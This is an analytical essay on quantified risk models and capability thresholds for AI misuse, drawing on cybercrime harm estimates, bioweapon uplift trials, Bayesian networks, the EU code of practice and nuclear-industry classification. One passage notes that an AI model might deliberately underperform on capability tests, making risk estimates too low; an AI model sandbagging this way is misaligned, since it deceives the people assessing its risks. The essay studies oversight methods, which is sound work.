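Anterola and colleagues used a simpler model to estimate how much harm a very capable AI model would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. They divide cybercrime into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate for each one:

Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attacks a year, P the chance that an attack succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The total is the sum over ten pathways. Three of the largest look like this without AI:

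| Pathway | Attacks a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion |

All ten add up to the baseline of $500 billion a year. That figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but not of stolen intellectual property. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024.

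For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step simulated network attack in six of ten trials, the calculation gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year. About $49.65 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and the other $18.25 billion comes from more skilled attackers.

Most of the inputs are the authors' assumptions. They chose the number of attacks, the success rates and the harm per success to make the pathways add up to $500 billion, so the large share of ordinary fraud is an assumption, not a finding. They also assumed how much AI would increase attacks and successes, and how far access controls would reduce the harm. They left out how AI helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They ran no simulations, so the results are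 single figures without ranges.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm wherever the true baseline lies in its 90% interval. That range covers uncertainty only in the baseline, and the effect of AI is also a guess. But even at the lowest baseline, $100 billion, the added harm would be about $13.6 billion, so the estimate would have to be about 14 times too high for the claim to fail.

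The larger weakness is the $1 billion threshold, which is only 0.2% of the central baseline, so almost any tool that criminals found useful would cross it. The figure comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to damage from a single incident, but the risk model adds up millions of small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Their result supports the view that public access would do substantial harm, but it does not show that the AI model could cause a catastrophe.

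### Why the method gave no threshold for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so analysts cannot observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They also have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

One analysis divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI helps most where an attacker lacks information, and much less where the obstacle is materials, equipment or hands-on skill. Some tests of knowledge are already too easy for the best models. No test combines coverage of all six stages, room for scores to improve, and acceptance beyond one company.

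In Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, measured uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of two. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be noise. In an earlier experiment at RAND, a research institute, teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet (Mouton et al., 2024).

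If they had the data, Anterola and colleagues would require a developer to add safeguards when AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the simulations. They would count only gains at the stages where materials or practical skill are the main obstacle, because they believe gains elsewhere would leave the overall chance unchanged.

The formula doesn't support that reason. When every stage must succeed, doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance. Suppose an attack has three stages with chances of 20%, 5% and 5%, so that it succeeds 0.05% of the time. If AI raised the first chance to 100%, the attack would succeed 0.25% of the time, five times as often. Help with planning matters unless attackers would nearly always have planned successfully without it. The overall chance would still be small, but for an attack that would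 kill a million people if it succeeded, expected deaths per attempt would rise from 500 to 2,500.

Nobody has published expert-panel estimates of AI's effect at each stage that include ranges and a clear baseline and that several companies accept. The lack of such estimates would matter under either rule. Anterola and colleagues regard this gap as a useful indication of what to measure next, but it doesn't help a developer that has to classify a model now.

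### Missing records and unlisted scenarios

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed quantified risk models of AI. Their report describes unsolved problems, from choosing scenarios to checking results. Murray co-wrote the report, so the criticism comes partly from people who want the method to succeed.

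Nuclear risk models depend on engineers being able to specify most of the ways a plant might fail, but general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to make a complete list. The Frontier Model Forum complains of a shortage of records, which extends even to cyberattacks because the common databases of software flaws don't note whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI, attacks made without AI will also become harder to find for use as a baseline.

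Advocates reply that nuclear engineers also consult experts when they lack records, and that a model should help people make reasonable decisions, not predict the future exactly. They could add that screens also depend on beliefs about harm, as the network-attack trigger does. But a screen depends on such a belief only when somebody sets the threshold, while a risk model depends on it every time a developer classifies a system.

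Risk models can underestimate risk when they leave out scenarios. Murray and colleagues favour attacks that have been common, and admit that this may leave out new ones, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program against driverless cars. They think the gap is small over the next twelve months. They also omit a term that analysts normally include for unlisted ways an attack could succeed. Participants in the workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk.

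A lower bound on risk can justify stricter treatment of a model but not clearance. If the listed scenarios already exceed what a regulator will accept, the unlisted ones only add to the risk. However, an estimate below the limit may leave out the dangerous scenarios, so a developer that relied on it to release a model would risk a false clearance. The estimate may not even be a lower bound, since guessing too high or leaving out defensive AI can inflate the total.

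For the most severe outcomes, Touzet and colleagues would require firm guarantees that unacceptable events cannot happen, rather than depend on probabilities alone. They would use estimates for other risks. They concede that developers cannot give strong guarantees for current AI systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Most risk models also represent a fixed attack against a fixed defence, although defenders repair flaws and attackers change tactics. Jackson and colleagues think models could include these reactions, but this would add more inputs that someone has to guess. The alternative is to rebuild simple models often, but participants doubted the field has the money or staff to do so.

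### Linked inputs and divided experts

An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think AI is equally likely to give a 10% or a 50% chance of success at each. An analyst who treats the steps as independent cubes the 30% average and gets a 2.7% chance that the attack succeeds. If one underlying skill determines all three chances, they are either all 10% or all 50%, and the attack's average chance of success is 6.3%, more than twice the analyst's estimate.

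Murray and colleagues account for some of the links between inputs. They ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have, and they take all the inputs in each simulation from the same expert, so that an optimist's figures stay together. But they don't account for the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. Covering every such link would be laborious because each pair of inputs would need its own estimate, and five inputs have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove.

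Errors in capability tests also carry over into any risk model that uses their scores. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI deliberately underperforms, the risk estimate for every scenario that uses the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a fuller risk model this possibility would outweigh every other input. Switching from a screen to a risk model therefore does not remove the need for good capability tests.

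Experts often disagree, and few know both AI and the relevant field well. Some workshop participants suggested people with strong forecasting records as partial substitutes, but it is unclear whether these forecasters can judge such technical questions. Advocates answer that a risk model at least shows which disagreements matter. In the invented attack above, expected harm ranges from $36 million to $54 million if experts put the chance of getting into a network with AI between 60% and 90%, and from $38 million to $192 million if they put the number of criminal groups between 20 and 100. Research on the number of groups would therefore be more useful than research on the chance of getting in.

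This is an advantage over a panel that votes on whether uplift is "significant", because the members might never discover why they disagree. But it does not settle how to classify a model. If the limit were $100 million, experts at the two ends of that second range would put the same model in different classes, and averaging their answers would only hide their disagreement.

### False precision and the chance of correction

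Participants in the workshop worried that adding detail to a risk model when data are thin gives a false sense of accuracy, because the results depend heavily on assumptions with little support. Advocates respond that analysts can publish ranges instead of single figures. They can also build several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and see where the results agree.

Two quantified risk models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank two safeguards the same way by how much damage each would prevent. This is a good reason to use the models to choose safeguards, but a weaker reason to use them for classification, because comparing a risk with a fixed limit requires a roughly correct figure.

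Nobody can yet show that a quantified risk model of AI is accurate. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that a catastrophe model for AI has no such test, and that waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Analysts can vary each input to see which guesses change the answer much, but this doesn't show whether the guesses are correct.

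Murray and colleagues reply that one advantage of an explicit number is that it can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly figures show no change, analysts know to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. One of the team's own risk models predicts that double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and also threaten to publish it, will rise substantially once AI models master BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to see.

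The reply is convincing for large effects on common crimes. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculated would raise the cost of cybercrime by about 14%, but estimates of the current cost differ by a factor of ten. Yearly estimates made with a consistent method might still reveal such an increase, but analysts would have to separate AI's effect from other causes while both the models and the attackers were changing.

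Analysts would have to wait for attacks to correct an estimate of biological weapons risk from real outcomes, but they can check some of the steps sooner by predicting the result of an uplift study before it begins. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions for cyberattacks, where the studies are easier to run. Accurate predictions would support the part of the model that links AI ability to success at a task, but not its estimates of how many people will attack or how much damage they will do.

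## The case for screens whose thresholds come from a risk model

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use a risk model to set the threshold of a capability screen in advance. Testers then classify each new system by what it can do, without estimating its risk. This keeps the main practical advantage of screens and gives a reason for putting the threshold at one level of ability instead of another.

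### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A company or regulator first states how much risk it will accept. Analysts then model the paths from an AI system's abilities to serious harm, starting with a few important scenarios because nobody can list them all. Finally, they set the threshold at the ability where risk would exceed the limit, using evidence such as near misses, small-scale harm and trends in capability. The same risk model can help them choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

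As a made-up example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model must not raise the annual chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 0.2 percentage points. Analysts estimate that a model that can only explain known attacks would raise it by 0.01 points, one that can carry out single steps of an attack by 0.1 points, and one that can complete whole attacks by 5 points. The regulator therefore sets the threshold at completing whole attacks, and testers only need to find out whether a new model can do that.

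Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They think this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may be unable to get the model or society may improve its defences. A stated limit on risk also lets a company treat different hazards consistently, by applying the same limit to deaths from cyberattacks as to deaths from biological weapons.

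The limit is hard to choose. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, but the accepted annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators must also decide whether to limit each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company has to make the same choice, because ten separate screens that each allow 0.2 points of added risk could together allow 2 points.

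### Why the estimates inform the threshold without determining it

Koessler and colleagues advise against applying this procedure mechanically, mainly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable. This is partly because no single organisation has all the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

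Developers also have an incentive to produce low estimates. If a company compares each model's estimated risk with a limit, it can see when a more favourable guess would let it release the model. The incentive is weaker, but still present, when the estimates only help to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking outside assessors to each estimate a single stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, so that no assessor controls the total.

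A company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of being barred from releasing the AI model. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax if the AI model's benefits are large or it has good reason to distrust the estimates.

This discretion is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk. It could therefore tighten its thresholds when that was easy and otherwise ignore the estimates. Koessler and colleagues mention that a regulator might be able to veto releases that exceed a risk limit. Letting the regulator also veto thresholds that a company keeps despite its own risk estimates would remove much of the problem.

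### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

Developers have made little visible progress towards thresholds of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that companies' cyber thresholds generally contained no explicit probabilities. A few contained other numbers, such as the AI company Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find new software flaws. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a threshold of a doubling in attackers' productivity, but later dropped it. These figures measure how much an AI system helps attackers, but without a risk model nobody can tell whether the risk from a tenfold fall in cost is acceptable.

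Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When analysts enter new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

A very small network for phishing might have arrows from two variables, the quality of AI-written messages and the performance of email filters, to a third, whether losses exceed an intolerable level. This table gives invented chances of intolerable losses:

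| | Filters fall behind | Filters keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| Messages below expert quality | 4% | 1% |
| Messages of expert quality | 30% | 5% |

If analysts think there is a 40% chance that filters will fall behind, the estimated chance of intolerable losses is 2.2% with weaker messages and 15% with expert-quality ones. A regulator that accepts at most a 10% chance of such losses would therefore set the threshold at expert quality. If better filters later cut the chance of falling behind to 10%, the chance of intolerable losses with expert-quality messages would drop to 7.5%, and expert quality would no longer call for extra safeguards.

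The threshold has moved although the AI model is the same. This makes the screen more accurate but weakens it as a commitment, because a company that wanted to release a model could look for evidence of better filters to justify moving the threshold. Reviewing thresholds on fixed dates, instead of whenever a model is ready, would make this harder.

Analysts can also run a network backwards. They assume that losses have become intolerable and infer which variables probably contributed. This helps them decide which abilities to test.

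Filling in the tables is much harder than drawing the arrows. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional ones. They also report that recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. But not every click leads to a loss, and the rise may have causes besides AI, so experts would still have to supply many of the probabilities. Each yes-or-no influence on a variable also doubles the size of its table, so a variable with five needs 32 rows and one with ten needs 1,024.

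As with other risk models of AI, there are no records against which to validate a network, so Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as whether its structure matches known attack methods and whether it predicts new incidents. In their later workshop report, they add that standard networks cannot represent feedback loops between attackers and defenders.

A network also cannot determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society, not statistics. They adapted their sample threshold from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). It applies when AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope with, or shifts the threat rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this wording keeps some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds. Someone must still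 decide what counts as "dramatic" before the network can estimate the probability of such a shift.

### What the European code requires

The European Union has moved closer to requiring risk models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Providers may choose another way to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

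Companies that sign the code commit to a full assessment of an AI model's systemic risks, at least before they put it on the market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and assess the model again. The analysis must include tests of the AI model, as well as a risk model and an estimate for each risk.

Signatories must also write down and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, including a series of risk tiers, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and review the whole framework at least once a year after release. This resembles the proposal of Koessler and colleagues in that companies must say in advance what risk they will accept. But each company writes its own criteria, whereas Koessler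 and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because the public bears the harm.

Signatories to the code promise "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that the code does not define the term and that specialists disagree on what qualifies. The code allows a company to use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

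### How precise the estimate must be

The break-even probabilities in the earlier examples follow one rule, which also shows when a rough estimate is enough. Let C be the yearly cost of safeguards, L the loss they would prevent, and p the yearly probability that the AI model would otherwise cause that loss. The safeguards are worth having when the expected loss, p × L, exceeds C, which means p exceeds C/L. If safeguards cost $20 million a year and the loss would be $10 billion, the break-even probability is 0.2% a year. The regulator in the earlier cyberattack example could have set its limit this way.

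Suppose experts now give ranges for the three abilities in that example:

| What the AI model can do | Estimates of p | Safeguards worth having? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain known attacks | 0.001% to 0.1% | No |
| Carry out single steps | 0.01% to 1% | Unsettled |
| Complete whole attacks | 1% to 20% | Yes |

Even the lowest estimate for a model that can complete whole attacks is five times the threshold, so the experts can classify it without agreeing on a single figure. But their estimates of the expected loss from a model that can carry out single steps range from $1 million to $100 million a year, so experts at the two ends would put it in different classes.

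Someone who has to classify that model anyway must decide how much weight to give each end of the range. If 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, and the safeguards are worth having. They are still worth having as long as the higher figure has at least a one-in-five chance of being right. The earlier example used a best guess of 0.1%, which put this model below the threshold. Using a best guess and ignoring the upper end of the range can therefore set a threshold too high.

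The company can use the same figures to calculate how much further research is worth. If the two estimates are equally likely, a study that revealed the true one would have a 50% chance of showing that the company could skip the safeguards. Skipping them would save $19 million a year, which is the $20 million cost of the safeguards minus $1 million of expected loss. The study is therefore worth up to $9.5 million a year. A similar study of either of the other two abilities would be worth nothing, because no result within the range would change the decision.

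The calculation assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half of the expected loss, the line would rise to 0.4%. If they prevented a tenth, it would rise to 2%, and the estimates of 1% to 20% would fall on both sides of it. Safeguards also prevent less harm if attackers can switch to a competitor's model. A company could use this to justify weak safeguards, and its competitors could justify theirs in the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

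It also assumes that people can express losses in money. An attack that killed 1,000 people would count as a $10 billion loss if a regulator valued each life at $10 million. At $2 million a life, the loss would be $2 billion and the line would rise to 1%.

A third assumption is that a catastrophe should be weighted only by its size. Some regulators give larger accidents extra weight. The Dutch nuclear authority accepts a one-in-100,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a one-in-10-million chance of one that kills 100. A tenfold rise in deaths cuts the acceptable probability by a factor of 100. If a regulator counted a $10 billion loss as $100 billion, the line would fall to 0.02%, and nearly all of the range from 0.01% to 1% would lie above it.

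### When losses have no limit

As L grows, the threshold C/L falls towards zero. For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the value of everything the world produces in a year, safeguards costing $20 million would be justified at a probability of one in five million. If the loss is human extinction and nobody will put a finite value on it, any probability above zero justifies the safeguards.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of safety cases for AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm appear infinite. A screen built on that basis would put every AI model with a conceivable path to catastrophe in the stricter class, so it would hardly sort models at all. The same reasoning would justify any safeguard that lowered the chance even slightly, however burdensome. It can also support opposite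 decisions, since withholding a model that might help prevent a deadly pandemic could carry an unlimited expected loss too.

Feakins and colleagues answer with a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a system must keep reducing its risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They may then accept the remaining risk and deploy the system. Many industries combine the principle with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

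The principle lets developers stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be disproportionate to the benefit. But if the loss is infinite, so is the benefit of making it even slightly less likely, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. A developer who stops on these grounds has therefore put a finite value on the catastrophe, perhaps without realizing it. For example, a company that judges $1 billion too much to pay to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has valued extinction at less than $1,000 trillion.

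When losses are finite, the principle fits the calculation well and makes it more cautious. If "grossly disproportionate" means that costs exceed benefits tenfold, the threshold for the $10 billion attack falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. But somebody has to choose the multiple, and critics have long complained that the principle is vague.

Regulators could avoid putting a value on extinction by setting a maximum probability directly, as they already do for accidents that kill many people. The limit would presumably be very low, perhaps one in a million a year or less, and current risk models of AI are far too rough to distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000. A developer could therefore show that an AI system met the limit only by showing that it lacked the abilities a catastrophe would require. For the most extreme harms, regulators can use a risk model to help identify which abilities to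 test for, but not to decide how much of an ability is acceptable.

### Whether the threshold hides a weak model

Critics can object that this procedure turns a guess into a rule. The risk estimates for a model that can complete whole attacks might come from a few experts. Once a company adopts that ability as its threshold, testers and regulators see only a pass or fail, not the range of estimates from 1% to 20%. A company that estimated risk before every release would at least have to confront the uncertainty each time.

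The reply is that other screens, such as the network-attack trigger, also depend on beliefs about harm, but their designers usually leave those beliefs unstated. When a company shows how it derived its threshold, outsiders can check whether the whole range lies above the line, and can redo the calculation if they think the loss or the cost is wrong. Jackson and colleagues make a related point in their workshop report, that building a risk model exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence even before anyone adds numbers.

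This reply holds only if the company publishes the ranges and the values of C and L along with the threshold. It is also weaker for a model that can carry out single steps of an attack, because the estimates do not settle how to classify such a model. Setting a threshold at that level means judging which experts to believe, and the company should say so. Publication also cannot reveal a path to harm that all the experts overlooked, so a range below the threshold is still weak grounds for clearing a model.

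The cost of safeguards is as easy to manipulate as the probability. If a company claimed that its safeguards cost $200 million a year instead of $20 million, the line would rise to 2%, and some estimates for whole attacks would no longer be above it. Companies know their costs and lost sales much better than any regulator, so outside reviewers would have to check those figures as carefully as the estimates of risk.

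## How high-hazard industries sort hazards by threshold

Since 2004, American nuclear plants have been allowed to use a full risk model to help sort their equipment into classes. They use the model to justify relaxing protections they already have. Regulators of chemical sites, dams and government nuclear facilities mostly sort by a physical quantity, or by the harm an accident would do, without estimating how likely the accident is. Thresholds such as a tonnage or a dose mainly determine instead which sites must study their hazards more closely.

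### Nuclear components in four classes

For decades, American regulators chose a set of accidents that every nuclear reactor had to withstand, such as a large leak of cooling water, and labeled the equipment needed to deal with them "safety-related". This equipment required "special treatment", meaning tests, inspections and paperwork beyond normal industrial practice. Regulators decided which components needed this stricter treatment without calculating probabilities.

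Regulators chose those accidents before they had much experience of running plants. By 2005 American plants had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years and each had its own PRA, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry guide also known as NEI 00-04. The PRAs showed that some equipment classed as safety-related hardly affected safety, while some equipment not classed that way affected it considerably.

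In 1997, the South Texas Project nuclear plant won permission to relax quality checks on parts rated unimportant in its probabilistic risk assessment. Other rules still made those parts expensive to replace, and in 2001 the plant won exemptions from many of those rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) then offered every plant a similar option, known as 10 CFR 50.69.

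The rule keeps the old label and adds a second yes-or-no question, whether the component is safety-significant. The two answers together give four "risk-informed safety classes", or RISC:

| Class | Safety-related? | Safety-significant? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Special treatment continues |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | The operator must make sure the part performs as well as the PRA assumes |
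| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Looser rules on inspection, testing and repair replace special treatment |
| RISC-4 | No | No | No new requirements |

Operators save money on RISC-3 parts, but they can't remove them or let them stop working. They must still have "reasonable confidence" that each part would perform its function in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as a lower level of assurance than special treatment provides.

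### Two measures of importance

The federal rule *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a nuclear plant that chooses to use it to have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The PRA must cover at least the accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant while it runs at full power, and other experts must review it against a standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses. One of the PRA's main results is the core-damage frequency, which is how often engineers expect an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel.

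Analysts then change one component at a time in the model and see how far this frequency moves. They use two measures:

- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed.
- Risk achievement worth is the number of times greater the risk would be if the component always failed.

For example, suppose a PRA gives a core-damage frequency of 2.00 per 100,000 years. The figure would be 1.98 if a certain pump never failed and 3.00 if it always did.

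Fussell-Vesely importance = (2.00 − 1.98) / 2.00 = 0.01, or 1%

Risk achievement worth = 3.00 / 2.00 = 1.5

The industry guide sets a cut-off for each of the two measures and a third cut-off for failures that disable several similar components at once. The table compares the pump with a valve the guide uses as an example.

| Measure | Cut-off | Pump | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Above 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0108 |
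| Risk achievement worth | Above 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Risk achievement worth, shared failure | Above 20 | Not calculated | 54 |

A component that exceeds any one of these thresholds is a candidate for the safety-significant class. The pump qualifies because of its share of the risk, although the increase in risk is below the threshold. The valve qualifies both because its share of the risk is too large and because the plant would be in serious danger if it and two similar valves all failed to open.

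The first two measures identify different kinds of important part. The pump's figures imply that it fails about one time in 50. If the operator replaced it with one that failed a tenth as often, its share of the risk would drop to about 0.1%, and neither measure would exceed its cut-off. A very reliable part that the whole plant depends on can account for little of the risk and still be safety-significant, because losing it would greatly increase the risk. For example, if perfect reliability would lower the core-damage frequency only from 2.00 to 1.999, the part accounts for 0.05% of the risk. But if certain failure would raise the frequency to 30, losing the part would make the risk 15 times as high.

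The Nuclear Energy Institute took these cut-offs from earlier, similar uses, not from a calculation of how much risk is acceptable. They are also relative to the plant's total risk. The pump adds about one core-damage accident in five million years. In a plant with ten times the core-damage frequency, a pump that added the same amount would account for only 0.1% of the risk and fall below both cut-offs. The measures therefore rank a component within its plant and don't show whether the risk it adds is large or small in absolute terms.

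Combining different hazards raises a similar problem. A component might account for 10% of the core-damage risk from earthquakes, but if earthquakes cause only 1% of the plant's total risk, that contribution is 0.1% of the total. Analysts calculate both figures. They start with the component's share of each hazard's risk because estimates for earthquakes and fires tend to be more pessimistic than those for ordinary equipment faults, and combining them too early could hide components that matter in ordinary faults.

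### Checks on the risk model

A component that falls below every cut-off must still pass several tests before the operator can relax its treatment. Analysts first rerun the PRA with the chance of human error at the top of its plausible range, then at the bottom, and do the same for shared failures. The optimistic runs are as necessary as the pessimistic ones because, when the assumed rate of operator mistakes is high, those mistakes account for most of the total risk and every valve appears to contribute little.

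A safety-related component must also pass a test of "defence in depth", meaning several independent protections against the same accident. Analysts assume that the component and any identical parts rated low have failed, then count the other systems that could do its job. The plant needs more backups for events that happen more often. An ordinary reactor shutdown, which may happen every few years, requires two redundant systems or at least three separate sets of equipment. One redundant automatic system is enough for a large leak of cooling water, which is expected less than once in 1,000 years.

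This test uses rough frequencies but not the component's importance scores. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defends the approach by arguing that every engineering analysis, including a PRA, leaves some uncertainty that has not been quantified and some that cannot be. So even with thousands of reactor-years of data, the regulator does not rely on the risk model alone to clear a safety-related component.

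The results go to a panel of at least five experts, who between them must know the plant's operation, design, systems, safety analysis and PRA. A simple majority can decide. The panel may move a component from the low class to the significant one, but it can't move a component down if the main risk model or the defence-in-depth test rated it significant. If the panel thinks the analysts misrepresented a component, it can send it back for a new evaluation. It has more freedom to downgrade a component that was rated significant only by a fire or earthquake model, or by one of the reruns with different assumptions. These one-way rules make false clearances less likely but increase false alarms.

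The last check is for combined risk, which judging components one by one can miss. If 50 components each account for 0.4% of the risk through separate accidents, each is below the 0.5% cut-off, but together they account for 20%. If looser treatment made all of them fail three times as often, the core-damage frequency would rise by 40%.

Analysts therefore increase the failure rates of all low-significance parts at once, by a factor of perhaps three to five, and compare the result with the Commission's guidelines on acceptable increases in risk. If the increase is too large, the Nuclear Energy Institute advises lowering the Fussell-Vesely cut-off, for example from 0.005 to 0.0025, and sorting the parts again. This check ties the cut-off to absolute risk, which the initial sorting did not do. Koessler and colleagues want AI thresholds to work the same way, with people adjusting them until the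 total risk is acceptable.

The guide says so many parts are extremely unlikely to deteriorate together, because staff would notice the extra failures and correct the cause. When analysts choose the factor, they must consider whether the plant's monitoring could detect a change of that size. At least once every two refuelling outages, operators must also review new failure data and update the PRA and the classes where necessary.

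### Radioactive inventory and dose

The US Department of Energy (DOE) sorts its laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. A single risk model like those used for reactors would often be out of proportion to the hazard at these facilities. Under its *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018), a category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site boundary, a category 2 facility could cause such harm across the site, and a category 3 facility could cause it only near the facility. Facilities "below category 3" hold too little material to fall into any of these categories.

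Category 1 is mostly for reactors with a thermal power of at least 20 megawatts. For category 2, the threshold for each radioactive substance is the amount that, if released, would give a person just under 300 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem. For category 3, it is the amount that would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem. The original thresholds drew on a whole-body dose limit for workers of 5 rem a year. If a facility holds several substances, its operator divides the amount of each by its threshold for a category and adds the results. The facility falls in that category if the total is 1 or more.

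Engineers do not estimate how likely a release is. When they analyse possible accidents to set the final category, they assume that no safety equipment or procedure prevents the release or limits its effects. Under the standard, they may not dismiss an operational accident just because its estimated chance is below one in a million a year. They may leave out physically impossible events and those that would require a long series of unlikely human errors for which there is no motive. The second exception depends on a judgment about likelihood, though not a numerical one.

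The classification can have two steps. The first compares the facility's maximum inventory with the thresholds, without detailed calculation. In the second, a hazard analysis may justify changing a threshold. For example, the category 2 thresholds are based on one-thousandth of a powder getting into the air. If an analysis shows that no more than one ten-thousandth could do so at a particular facility, the threshold becomes ten times higher and the facility may drop to a lower category. The same method can raise a facility's category if a larger fraction of the material could escape.

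However, a facility that the first step puts below category 3 never reaches the second. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal body that oversees safety at the department's defence sites. Its *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) points out that a facility below category 3 could be in the wrong class if an accident there would release a larger fraction of its radioactive material than the standard assumes. The screen would then have falsely cleared the facility and exempted it from the analysis that would reveal the mistake.

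Facilities in categories 1 to 3 need a documented analysis of accidents and a set of safety controls, although those in category 3 may simplify parts of the analysis. Facilities below category 3 are exempt from these requirements, but they should still have controls to keep their inventory below the threshold.

### Disagreement over an exact threshold

The thresholds depend on assumptions about how material spreads and what it does in the body, even though counting curies, the standard's unit of radioactivity, sounds more objective than judging whether an AI model gives "significant" help to a criminal. In 2021 the department allowed its contractors to use any of three documents to classify a facility. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board compared the category 2 thresholds in the 2018 standard with those in a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's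 nuclear weapons branch.

| Substance | 2018 standard (curies) | Weapons branch directive (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 258,000 | 781,000 |
| Uranium-235 | 954 | 2,620 |
| Plutonium-238 | 73.7 | 176 |
| Plutonium-239 | 67.6 | 162 |

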